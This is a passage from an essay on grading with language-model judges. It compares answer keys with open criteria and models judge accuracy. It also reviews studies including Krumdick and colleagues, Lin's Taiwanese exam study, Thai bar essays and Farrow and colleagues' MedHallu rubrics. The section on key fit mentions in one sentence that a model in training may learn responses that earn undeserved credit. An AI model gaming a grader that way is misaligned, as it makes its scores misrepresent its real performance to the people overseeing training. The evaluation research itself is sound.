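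Sadler's first reason is that any list of criteria is a sample. Published essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler assembled a collection of more than 50 from such lists, and it was still not exhaustive. Some essays will have an important merit or fault that a given list leaves out. An examiner who has promised students to use only the list must ignore it, even though it may be the most important thing about the essay. Some of these qualities cannot go on any list, because experienced examiners recognise them but cannot put them into words.

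Adding up the verdicts creates further problems. An essay that barely addresses the question can still earn marks for polish, much as Response B earned nearly half marks in the fever example. A sum also ignores that two qualities together may matter more or less than they do separately, and six criteria form 15 such pairs. Sadler doesn't think a longer list would help, because the more an examiner divides the work, the harder it is to work out how the parts fit together.

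Many examiners form an overall impression first. When the total of the marks for each criterion disagrees with that impression, they often adjust individual marks until the two match. Sadler takes this as evidence that the examiners trust their overall judgement more than the formula.

Under Sadler's strict test, a list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or create outstanding work that falls short on some of them, or work that does well on all of them and still isn't good. The small medical model whose rubric score rose while its answers got worse is nearly a counterexample of the second kind, but it did not meet every criterion.

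Sadler's evidence for the argument is informal. It comes from conversations with academics, and Sadler doesn't count how often a list gives the wrong grade. Sadler also concedes that these observations don't establish the case for holistic marking, in which the examiner judges the work as a whole. Holistic marks can vary with the quality of the previous script, what the examiner knows about the student, and the examiner's fatigue.

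For model judges, Sadler's argument is more a case against fixed lists of either kind than a case for open criteria over answer keys. A rubric containing only the open criteria "coherence" and "originality" still has no place for an unexpected merit. A judge can take account of such a merit only if part of the rubric is broad enough to cover it, or if the judge gives its own overall rating after reading the list. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with such an overall rating, which fits Sadler's view but doesn't show that unexpected merits were the reason. The argument has little force against an answer key for a question with one correct value.

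### Forms in between

Rubric authors can write criteria that fall between stating the answer and stating only a standard. The table lists six ways to write the criterion about urgency, ordered roughly by how much they leave to the judge, from least to most.

| Form | Wording | What the judge has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | "Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today" | Recognition of the same advice in other words |
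| Closed list | "Tells the parent to call the doctor now or go to an emergency department" | The same, for either alternative |
| Open-ended list | "Tells the parent to call the doctor now, or to do something equally urgent" | Whether an unlisted action is as urgent |
| Advisory key | "Expected advice: a doctor sees the baby today. Accept other sound advice" | Nothing more if the response matches, and medical judgement if it doesn't |
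| Named requirement | "States how soon a doctor should see the baby" | Whether the stated time is soon enough |
| Open criterion | "Gives sound advice on urgency" | What sound advice would be |

A named requirement specifies what a response should contain but not what the correct content is. Pan and colleagues give the example of requiring a recommended length of stay for each destination. This solves the problem with completeness, since even a judge that knows nothing about the destinations can notice when the length of stay is missing. But the requirement doesn't cover whether the recommendation is right, so a judge that reads it literally will accept an itinerary that recommends 20 minutes for Rome. To reject that itinerary, the judge has to know something about Rome.

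School mark schemes often list alternative answers. In one of Bramley's examples, a question asks for two types of rock and the scheme accepts "Any two from: igneous, sedimentary, metamorphic", so the marker only has to compare the response with the list. A geography question asks why Botswana has a higher death rate than the United States. Its scheme lists eight ideas for three marks, but introduces them with "Ideas such as" and ends with "etc.", so the marker has to decide whether an idea that isn't listed deserves credit.

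On one- and two-mark questions, agreement between examiners was about four percentage points lower when the mark scheme listed more acceptable points than there were marks. Accepting only one answer could raise agreement, but Bramley warns that this would make the question a worse test because students with other valid answers would lose marks.

Additional notes can make a list harder to apply. Some schemes name answers to reject, such as a particular wrong explanation of why carbon monoxide is poisonous. Markers agreed less when such notes were added to schemes that otherwise gave a single answer, or to schemes for short points-based questions. Bramley suggests that the notes interrupt simple matching, or that a marker may match a response to a listed wrong answer and give credit for it. The data show only an association, and scheme writers may add these notes to questions that are already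 difficult to mark.

In some mark schemes, the key depends on the response. Under a rule called "error carried forward", a student who gets an early figure wrong can still earn marks for using it correctly later. The value in the scheme no longer applies, so the marker must work out what the student's own figure should have led to. Bramley notes that earlier research found that markers were less accurate on such questions.

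An advisory key contains the expected answer and an instruction to accept others that are equally good. How much it leaves to the judge depends on the response. The judge needs to do little more than match a proof that follows the expected route against the key, but has to scrutinize a proof by another route as closely as it would under an open criterion. Levels-based marking shows a similar dependence on the response. In *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability*, Pinot de Moira found that most of the variation in reliability came from peculiarities of individual responses. When a response doesn't match an advisory key, the judge also has to work out whether it is a good alternative or a mistake, and may need the knowledge that the key was meant to replace.

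## How much of the author's knowledge each form passes on

A judge draws on its training and the text in its prompt. When the rubric's author has information the judge lacks, the criteria have to include that information. In the river-crossing puzzle, "Concludes that the minimum is three crossings" gives the judge the answer, which "Finds the correct minimum" omits.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that if two situations call for different verdicts but look identical to the judge, the judge must be wrong in one of them. In one of their cases, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't settle the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first passage gave a range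 of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, also checked claims with and without source documents. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best judge without the documents scored 0.59 and the worst judge with them scored 0.78. The result shows that what a judge reads can matter more than which judge a developer chooses, though a source document isn't an answer key.

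### The argument for answer keys

The case for writing the answer into the criteria has five premises:

1. The author knows the answer.
2. The author can write the answer into criteria.
3. Matching a response to a stated answer takes less ability than judging the response unaided.
4. The judge follows the text of the criteria.
5. A response deserves credit exactly when it matches the criteria.

If all five premises hold, a judge that couldn't answer a question can grade responses to it about as well as one that could. Each premise can be tested, and each fails in some cases.

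Errors in the key refute premise 1. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked GPT-4's reference answers to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Fifteen of these answers were wrong or reached the right conclusion by invalid reasoning. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but authors also write rubrics for harder ones.

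Premise 2 fails when the author can't put the knowledge into words, as with the qualities that Sadler's examiners recognise but cannot describe. It also fails when there are too many good answers to list. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned two multiple-choice benchmarks into questions with written answers. They kept only questions that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without the options. This removed more than half of the questions. They also say that simple answer matching doesn't suit translation, summarisation, theorem proving or coding.

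Tasks that judges grade better unaided than by matching responses to a reference answer would refute premise 3. On competition mathematics, the evidence favours the premise. Chandak and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, given the reference answer to match against, reached an agreement of 0.97 with the correct verdicts, where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek v3, which is almost 400 times larger, reached 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), models of 8 and 14 billion parameters couldn't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones without the key on numerical questions about solar-cell materials.

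Checking a response directly is sometimes easier than matching it to a reference answer. Suppose the task is to draw a network that contains a loop. A judge can simply look for the loop. Matching the drawing to a reference network would require working out whether two networks with different labels have the same structure, and a mismatch wouldn't show that the response was wrong. Matching also takes some ability, and Chandak and colleagues say models from about 2023 did it poorly.

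Premise 4 fails when a judge misreads the key or overrules it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one that bases its verdict on the reference it receives and examines failures that come from the judge's own knowledge.

One good response that doesn't match the reference, or one bad response that does, would refute premise 5. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes correct responses that are less specific than the reference, or that give only some of the answers to a question with many. Judges that rely only on references mark these responses down, while judges without a reference tend to credit wrong answers.

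News summaries are a hard case for this premise because many different summaries of an article are acceptable. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct reference summary instead of the article, it scored 0.55 at finding errors, no better than the 0.57 it scored with neither. Giving the judge the article alone raised its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors, but adding the reference summary undid 82% of that gain.

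The high agreement figures from Chandak and colleagues don't test premise 5, because the correct verdicts came from comparing responses with a reference answer. A program did this for the mathematics questions, and people did it for the other benchmarks. The figures show that small models can match responses to a reference answer well, on questions where matching is the right way to grade.

### A simple model

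The premises don't have to hold perfectly for a key to be worth using. A simple model, with illustrative numbers and pass-or-fail verdicts, shows how much failure is acceptable.

Let q be the probability that the judge's verdict is right under an open criterion. Let m be the probability that the judge reads a key correctly and so gives the verdict the key calls for. Let f be the fit of the key, the share of responses for which the key, read correctly, gives the right verdict.

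With a key, the judge can arrive at the right verdict in two ways. It can correctly read a key that fits, which has probability fm if misreadings are independent of fit. Or it can misread a key that doesn't fit, so that the two errors cancel, with probability (1 − f)(1 − m). Adding these gives:

accuracy with the key = fm + (1 − f)(1 − m)

The key is better than the open criterion when this is greater than q. For any judge that reads keys correctly more than half the time, that means:

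f > (q + m − 1) / (2m − 1)

Suppose the judge reads the key correctly 95% of the time and the key fits 90% of responses. The judge's accuracy with the key is then 0.855 + 0.005, or 0.86. A weak judge with q = 0.65 benefits from any key that fits more than 67% of responses, and this one raises its accuracy by 21 points. A strong judge with q = 0.92 would need a key that fits more than 97% of responses, so this one lowers its accuracy by six points.

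Even if the strong judge followed the key perfectly (m = 1), its accuracy would be f, so with a 90% key it would be right only 90% of the time. A developer who replaces a weaker judge with a better one and keeps the old rubrics may therefore get lower accuracy than the new judge would have reached without them.

In terms of the argument, premise 3 amounts to the claim that m is greater than q, and premise 4 is a condition for m to be high. Premises 1, 2 and 5 concern f, which can fall for three reasons:

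- A false key, in which the author has the answer wrong. Correct responses fail, and responses that repeat the author's mistake pass.
- An unlisted valid answer, such as the nested-squares proof under a criterion that requires induction.
- An unlisted error, as when a student says that ATP powers the binding of actin and myosin and still meets all three criteria about muscle contraction.

Even a false key gives the right verdict on some responses. Suppose six of ten responses are correct, one repeats the author's mistake and three are wrong in other ways. The false key correctly rejects only those three, so its fit is 0.3. Fit therefore depends on the responses as well as the key, and the same rubric can fit one model's work better than another's. Fit can also fall during training if the model learns to produce responses that earn undeserved credit.

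Independence is the weakest assumption here, because a capable judge may depart from a key more often when the key is wrong. If the judge reaches the right verdict on half the responses that the key doesn't fit, and reads the key correctly on 95% of the rest, accuracy rises from 0.86 to 0.905. An advisory key, which includes an instruction to accept other sound answers, is meant to achieve this. But if that instruction also makes the judge depart from the key on 10% of the responses the key does fit, instead of 5%, accuracy falls back to 0.86.

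### Whether a judge has to know the answer

The argument for keys is strongest if q is low on questions the judge can't answer. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether q is low on such questions in *Do Before You Judge*. They used 21 tasks from seven datasets, with 100 questions per task. Eleven models served as judges, and three mostly weaker ones supplied the answers. Each judge answered every question itself and separately marked the other models' answers as correct or incorrect, one at a time. The researchers then compared each judge's verdicts on questions it had answered correctly with its verdicts on questions it had got wrong.

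On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects, all 11 judges scored more than 30 points higher on questions they could answer than on questions they couldn't. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 88.8 on questions it could answer and 32.7 on the rest.

Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring. The measure was F1, which combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct answers it recognised. F1 tends to fall when correct answers are rare, and questions a strong judge gets wrong tend to be hard for weaker models too. A judge that called every answer correct would score 82 if 70% of the answers were correct, and 26 if 15% were. The judges in the experiment leaned this way, and on MMLU-Pro the share of answers they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the true share.

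Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the judged answer was correct. Let G record whether the judge answered the question correctly, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the answer it judged was correct. With r for the ordinary correlation between two of these:

partial correlation of G and J = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

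Lin and colleagues highlight three datasets, which with 11 judges give 33 results. Twenty-five were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. They conclude that answering and judging are only weakly related.

That conclusion would weaken the case for keys, but a single correlation can hide an effect confined to some answers. A judge that tends to mark answers correct will usually be right about correct answers whether or not it knows the subject, so its knowledge matters mainly when an answer is wrong. Even then, knowledge wasn't enough for Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3, which scored only about 60% on wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly themselves, although the prompt told them to solve the question before judging.

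Krumdick and colleagues ran an experiment that a judge's bias toward marking responses correct can't distort. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the experimenters added the 40 MT-Bench questions after correcting their reference answers. Human graders marked 1,200 responses from six models. Judges then saw pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, in both orders, and had to pick the correct one. The table gives their agreement with the human graders (Cohen's kappa), split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

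| Judge | No reference, could answer | No reference, could not | Expert reference, could answer | Expert reference, could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it couldn't answer. The missing answer was probably the main cause, rather than the responses being harder to compare, because providing the expert reference restored most of the agreement with human graders. The graders also saw the reference, which may have raised their agreement with judges that used it, but this doesn't affect the comparison within the first two columns.

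This is better evidence than the F1 scores that q depends on the judge being able to answer the question. The dependence is loose, though, since Yi 1.5 34B judged poorly even where it knew the answer. All these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and a current cheap model could answer many more of the questions. The gap should matter most for questions near the limit of what a judge knows.

Both teams also gave judges their own answers as references, as Zheng and colleagues had done with GPT-4. The accuracy of such a reference depends on how often the judge is right. GPT-4o's own answers raised agreement in the paired test from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and lowered agreement from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't. Lin and colleagues found that self-written references improved judging on MMLU-Pro only for models that answered more than about half the questions correctly, a threshold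 they expect to vary between datasets. The references also made judging correlate much more strongly with answering, with 22 of the 33 partial correlations now above 0.5.

An answer key from another model can work nearly as well as one from an expert if it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' agreement with the human graders averaged 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with the expert's. When people edited the expert's answer to make it wrong, agreement fell to 0.21, well below the level with no reference.

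### What a criterion adds to the question

These experiments supply whole reference answers. A rubric may contain much less of the answer, and some of its criteria may only repeat the question. To measure this, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash pick out the criteria it could infer from the question alone. The table gives the rate of such criteria for all eight datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Inferable criteria |
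|---|---|---|
| PaperGym-20k | Research plans, for training | 3.7% |
| PaperGym-Innov | Research plans, judged on method | 4.7% |
| PaperGym-Design | Research plans, judged on experiments | 5.0% |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 11.9% |
| RubricHub Science | Science questions | 17.4% |
| ResearchQA | Questions drawn from survey articles | 19.2% |
| ResearchPlanGen-ML | Research plans in machine learning | 31.3% |
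| ResearchPlanGen-ArXiv | Research plans from scientific preprints | 34.1% |

A judge learns nothing new about the answer from a criterion that follows from the question. If the measurements are right, about a third of the criteria in the two ResearchPlanGen datasets pass on little of what the scientists who wrote the papers knew.

The remaining share can include arbitrary or mistaken requirements, which don't follow from the question either, so it doesn't measure how much knowledge is passed on. It is also unclear how the measure treats open criteria. "The experimental design is sound" might count as inferable, since any research question calls for sound experiments, or it might not.

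The rate also depends on which model makes the inference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash might use medical knowledge about fever in young babies to infer "Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today" from the parent's question. The criterion would then count as inferable, but it would still help a judge that lacked this knowledge. Seeing the criterion may also lead the model to overestimate how easily it could have been inferred. Wang and colleagues report no human check of these verdicts. Removing the key from the judge's prompt and measuring how far accuracy falls would show more directly what the key passes on.

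In PaperGym's own training runs, the judge also had the reference answer and was told to award a point only if the response met the criterion at least as well as the reference did. A low rate of inferable criteria is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would do with the rubric alone.

Criteria that reveal more of one answer can also fit fewer good responses. A criterion drawn from a paper's method is hard to infer from the question partly because other methods were possible. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a copy of itself that could see the criteria. The trained model scored 13.2 on PaperGym-Innov with criteria written from the question alone, 12.3 with criteria written from the question and answer together, and 14.2 with a selection from both. The differences are small and no judge graded the training responses, but the results don't suggest that criteria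 closer to the answer are always better.

None of the models that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 40 on either PaperGym benchmark, while GPT-5.1 scored 62 on ResearchPlanGen-ML and 77 on ResearchQA. The PaperGym tasks may be harder. Some sound plans may also have lost marks for choosing a different method from the paper's, and the share of inferable criteria doesn't measure how many marks were lost this way.

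## Exam answers and medical facts: what happens when the key is removed

One way to find out how an answer key affects a judge's grading is to have the judge grade the same answers again without it. Lin did this with questions from Taiwanese examinations. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) instead added relevant facts to the rubrics in stages and had judges grade the same medical answers with each version.

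### The Taiwanese examinations

Lin took 24 questions from three national examinations for the years 2024 to 2026. They cover eight subjects, including mathematics, chemistry, civics and Chinese. Ten call for short answers, ten for longer written ones and four for drawings, which the models described in words.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI frontier model, had already extracted the official answers and marking criteria from the published exam documents. Some criteria are all-or-nothing, while one essay criterion has 26 levels. Lin uses "rubric" to mean the official answer and the criteria together. The examining boards don't publish everything, so eight of the questions have no official answer and six have no criteria.

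Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna from the small tier of its family and Claude Sonnet 5 from the middle tier of Anthropic's, each answered all 24 questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort. This setting controls how much a model reasons before it replies. Lin added two artificial answer sheets to these six, one with the official answers and one blank. The same six configurations then each graded all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 verdicts.

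With more effort, Luna's average score rose from 0.79 to 0.93 of full marks, but raising a judge's effort changed the average mark by at most 0.006. Lin also had two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, grade every sheet once at each effort level. Their marks differed from the cheap judges' consensus by 0.030 to 0.039 on average. This is within the range for the cheap judges themselves, each of which differed from the consensus of the other five by 0.023 to 0.042.

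### Intraclass correlation

Lin measured agreement between judges with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = (variance between answers) / (variance between answers + variance between judges + remaining variance)

The variance between judges reflects how lenient or severe each one is in general. The remaining variance includes effects such as a judge being harsh on only one answer. An ICC of 1 means the judges are interchangeable, and an ICC of 0 means the marks don't reflect differences between the answers. Lin's version, ICC(2,1), describes the reliability of a single judge's mark. It requires judges to give the same marks, not just rank the answers in the same order.

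Suppose two judges mark three answers out of ten, and Judge 2 always gives two marks more than Judge 1.

| Answers | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Variance between answers | Variance between judges | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different in quality | 2, 5, 8 | 4, 7, 10 | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Similar in quality | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, give the usual bands for reading an ICC: below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good, and above 0.90 excellent. By those bands, agreement in the example falls from good to poor, even though the judges disagree by exactly two marks in both rows. The ICC falls only because marks vary less from answer to answer in the second row.

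Something similar happened on the six exam questions without criteria, most of which ask for an essay. Their ICC was 0.466, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for the other groups of questions, because the judges gave all six models' answers much the same mark. The low ICC doesn't mean that the judges disagreed more without criteria. The gap between the most lenient and the most severe judge averaged 0.080 of full marks on these questions, slightly less than on the questions with detailed criteria.

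### Removing the criteria, then the official answer

Lin varied the rubric while keeping the questions and answers the same, to separate the rubric's effect from that of the questions. This part of the study used the 12 questions with the most detailed criteria. The six judges graded all eight answer sheets again, once with the official answer but no criteria and once with neither.

| Measure | Full rubric | Official answer only | Neither |
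|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.628 |
| Change in average mark, as a fraction of full marks | | +0.016 | +0.074 |
| Spread between answers, relative to the full rubric | 100% | 114% | 68% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the average marks that the six sets of answers received on a question. The table gives the median spread across the five questions on which the full rubric clearly separated the answers.

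Removing the criteria made little difference. The judges became slightly more generous, and the average gap between the most lenient and most severe judge rose from 0.122 to 0.145. Removing the official answer as well lowered the ICC from good to moderate and raised the marks for the models' answers. The official answers, which are correct by definition, had earned 0.990 of full marks in the main study but now averaged 0.957.

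The judges' reasoning effort also mattered more without the official answer. Every judge's marks moved further from the consensus under the full rubric, and Luna's differed from it by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. That improvement is modest, but it is about twice as large as when the judges had the official answer. A judge without a key has to work out the answer itself, so it benefits from more reasoning, as premise 3 of the argument for keys predicts.

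Other experiments have found the same inflation. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated responses without a reference answer, and their ratings bunched near the top of the scale. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that judges were too generous even with a mark scheme. Without one, they largely stopped distinguishing good solutions from bad ones, though reasoning models were better at it.

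Removing general marking rules can also lower agreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models grade 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination. The models' agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.77 when they had both the official answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation. It fell to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the official answer. Removing the official answer again lowered agreement more, but the regulation had an effect, unlike Lin's criteria. The regulation explains how to grade a right or wrong conclusion together with good or bad reasoning, which a grader couldn't learn from the official answer alone.

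### What the official answer supplied

Removing the official answer affected the five questions behind the spread figures very differently. A mathematics question kept 108% of its spread and one civics question kept 102%. Two others kept between 30% and 36%, and the fifth kept 68%, the median. Lin's explanation is that the judges could work out the answers to the first two questions themselves, but could only check responses against the key on the two that lost the most spread.

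A judge that can solve the mathematics question can produce the missing key and compare each response with it. When a question depends on a fact it doesn't know, a judge can reason for longer and still be unable to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. It will then tend to score both similarly, and the spread of marks will shrink.

A judge may also know the subject but not what the examiners wanted. Suppose a geography question asks for one consequence of building a dam, and the answer key accepts only consequences for people living downstream. A judge without the key could verify that a response about fish migration is true and give it full marks, while an examiner with the key would give it none. More knowledge of geography wouldn't help the judge here, because the key supplies the examiners' decision about what deserves credit.

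This second explanation may account for part of Lin's result, since all six configurations wrote fairly good answers to the examination as a whole. The distinction matters for developers because a stronger judge could make up for missing knowledge but couldn't reliably guess an examiner's unstated decision. Lin's figures don't separate the two explanations, and five questions are too few to generalise from. Since the same six configurations both answered and graded the questions, a more direct test would compare each judge's grading of a question with the mark its own answer earned.

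The experiment also didn't test judges with the criteria alone, because Lin removed the official answer only after removing the criteria. Criteria for a short factual question can easily repeat the official answer. If these did, judges might have done just as well without the answer itself. The results therefore show that criteria add little when a judge already has the official answer, but not how well an answer-key rubric would work in place of that answer.

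Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with only the question and the response. This made no visible difference, because the six models' essays received marks within 0.04 of one another even with a 26-level criterion. The models may have written equally good essays, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart, and there is no way to know which without human marks. The case for the official answer therefore rests on the other nine questions and doesn't extend to essays.

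Detailed marking schemes appear to matter much more for mathematical proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) finds that hiding the schemes makes judges much worse at ranking attempts.

### Agreement and accuracy

No human marked any of the Taiwanese answers, so the ICC measures only how well the judges agreed with one another. Lin's artificial answer sheets are a limited check on whether the judges' marks were right. The judges gave the blank sheet zero every time, which is reassuring but easy. Giving the official answers high marks is also easy when those answers are in the judge's prompt. Neither check covers partly correct responses, where most marking disputes arise.

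An answer key can even lead judges to agree perfectly on wrong marks. In the simple model from the previous section, judges that always read the key correctly are right only when the key fits the response. If the key fit only 70% of responses, they would all give the same wrong verdict on the other 30%, and their ICC could still be 1.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* examines 26 short answers that were factually correct but marked wrong in a dataset because they didn't match its reference answers. Judges that saw only those references gave the answers average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that saw facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78. Averaging scores across several judges in the first group wouldn't have helped, since they all used the same faulty references.

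Judges can also share errors that don't come from a key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 mistakes that another automatic grader had made on criteria from HealthBench. Three language models repeated the mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, when 27.5% would be expected if their errors were independent. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that six models could agree almost perfectly with one another but less well with a panel of 12 people.

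The Thai bar essays show that such agreement can hide legitimate disagreement among examiners. Three essays reached the right conclusion without citing the section of law that the official answer treats as decisive. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 marks out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The grading regulation doesn't specify which is right. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then had 26 models grade the same essays, and none consistently took the stricter view. Across all 15 essays, agreement was 0.77 among the three frontier models and 0.36 among the examiners, but most of that difference came from the essays on which the examiners legitimately disagreed.

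The Linux examination study by Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues includes the human comparison that Lin's study lacks. Three instructors and four frontier models graded 1,200 student answers to questions that required writing commands. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, using the instructors' rubric, reached an ICC of 0.888 with the instructors' consensus. This is a different version of the measure that ignores a judge's general leniency, but the average difference in marks was also close to zero. The rubric improved all four models' agreement with the instructors, and it mattered more than which company's model did the grading.

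These results are encouraging for the accuracy of judges with keys, but they suggest a larger role for the criteria than Lin does. The prompts printed in the paper include the correct answer both with and without the rubric. If the experiment used them as printed, the rubric improved grading even for judges that already had the answer. (The text says the prompt without the rubric also lacked the answer, in which case the comparison combines the effects of the answer and the rubric.) The instructors' rubric listed alternative solutions, common mistakes and the marks to deduct for each. A judge cannot infer from a correct command how many marks to deduct for a missing option. Such criteria may bring models' marks closer to an examiner's even if they do little to increase agreement between models.

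Lin's cheap judges are also cheap only by 2026 standards. Luna and Sonnet 5 are recent models from two leading developers, and Lin acknowledges that the study doesn't show how much weaker a judge could be and still work. Farrow and colleagues tested older and smaller models in a field where many answers depend on specialist facts.

### Correct and false medical answers

Farrow and colleagues used MedHallu, a set of medical questions, each with a correct answer and a false one. The questions are adapted from the titles of research papers, and each correct answer is the conclusion of the paper's abstract. A language model wrote the false answers to resemble the correct ones. MedHallu labels each false answer easy, medium or hard according to how many of three strong models failed to detect it.

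They began with 1,000 pairs but discarded 510 in which the correct answer referred to its own study, in phrases such as "our findings". Such answers make little sense without the abstract. These answers also presented evidence, which the false answers rarely did, so a judge might have chosen between the two without checking any medical facts. Of the remaining 490 pairs, 134 were easy, 161 medium and 195 hard.

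The experiment compared three kinds of rubric:

- The generic rubric has 12 criteria, which Farrow and colleagues wrote by hand and used for every question. One of them is that the response must be medically accurate. Most are open criteria.
- OpenRubrics is a method in which a small model writes new criteria for each question, about eight on average. Its instructions call for universal principles, so the criteria remain fairly general.
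- RubricHub is a method in which several frontier models write criteria, which the system then combines and extends. The results averaged 29 criteria per question, and most of them named specific facts.

For a question about the cause of type 1 diabetes, for example, a specific criterion would be whether the answer identifies an autoimmune attack on the cells that produce insulin.

### Paired AUROC

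Three models graded the answers: Qwen3-14B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4.1, in order of increasing ability. They scored the correct and false answers separately against the same rubric. Farrow and colleagues then calculated how often the correct answer came out ahead, a measure they call the paired AUROC:

paired AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

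When GPT-4.1 graded the hard pairs with RubricHub, for example, the correct answer scored higher in 77.4% of them, the two tied in 3.6%, and the false answer scored higher in 19.0%. Ties count as half, so the paired AUROC is 0.774 + 0.018, or 0.792. A judge that scored at random or tied every pair would get 0.5.

AUROC depends only on which score is higher. A correct answer that scores 0.31 ranks above a false one that scores 0.30, even though a developer might want neither to pass. Counting ties as half keeps the comparison between rubrics fair. A rubric with 29 weighted criteria will produce fewer ties than one with 12, but if the extra criteria were irrelevant, they would break the ties at random and leave the AUROC about the same.

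### More specific rubrics

The table gives the paired AUROC for each rubric and judge.

| Pairs | Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.1 | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Generic | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 | 0.211 |
| All | OpenRubrics | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 | 0.043 |
| All | RubricHub | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 | 0.041 |
| Hard | Generic | 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.641 | 0.244 |
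| Hard | OpenRubrics | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.069 |
| Hard | RubricHub | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.792 | 0.056 |

With the generic rubric, the judge's ability made a large difference. On the hard pairs, Qwen3-14B did worse than chance and preferred the false answer in 47% of them. Farrow and colleagues note that the hard false answers tend to be confidently wrong, and they often outscored the correct ones on relevance, completeness and similar criteria. A judge that couldn't recognise the factual error had little reason to prefer the correct answer.

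With RubricHub, the gap between the judges shrank to about a fifth. Qwen3-14B's score on all pairs rose by 0.20, to almost exactly GPT-4.1's score with the generic rubric, while GPT-4.1 gained only 0.03. Specific facts in the rubric made up for most of the difference between a 14-billion-parameter model and a much more capable one.

A small gap between judges doesn't always mean the rubric is good, however. OpenRubrics narrowed the gap almost as much as RubricHub did, but mainly by making the best judge worse. GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.794 with the generic rubric to 0.669, while the other two judges' scores barely improved. The OpenRubrics criteria apparently neither supplied the facts the weaker judges needed nor prompted GPT-4.1 to use its own knowledge. This could have looked like a success if the experiment had measured only agreement between judges.

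Specific criteria can also make a capable judge perform worse. On the easy pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 0.933 with the generic rubric and 0.907 with RubricHub. On the medium pairs, its score fell from 0.863 with the generic rubric to 0.798 with RubricHub. The confidence intervals overlap, so these losses may be due to chance, but the simple model does predict losses for a judge that is usually right on its own.

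### Deleting the facts

To find out which criteria separated the answers, Farrow and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna sort the 5,633 RubricHub criteria for the hard pairs into two groups. A criterion counted as fact-checking if someone could settle it by checking a reference source. The rest, such as those about tone, structure or general coverage of a topic, required judgement. About 79% were fact-checking criteria. This division is similar but not identical to the one between answer-key and open criteria.

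They then deleted the fact-checking criteria and recalculated GPT-4.1's scores on the hard pairs.

| Outcome | All criteria | Without fact-checking criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer scores higher | 77.4% | 46.7% |
| Tie | 3.6% | 39.0% |
| False answer scores higher | 19.0% | 14.4% |
| Paired AUROC | 0.792 | 0.662 |

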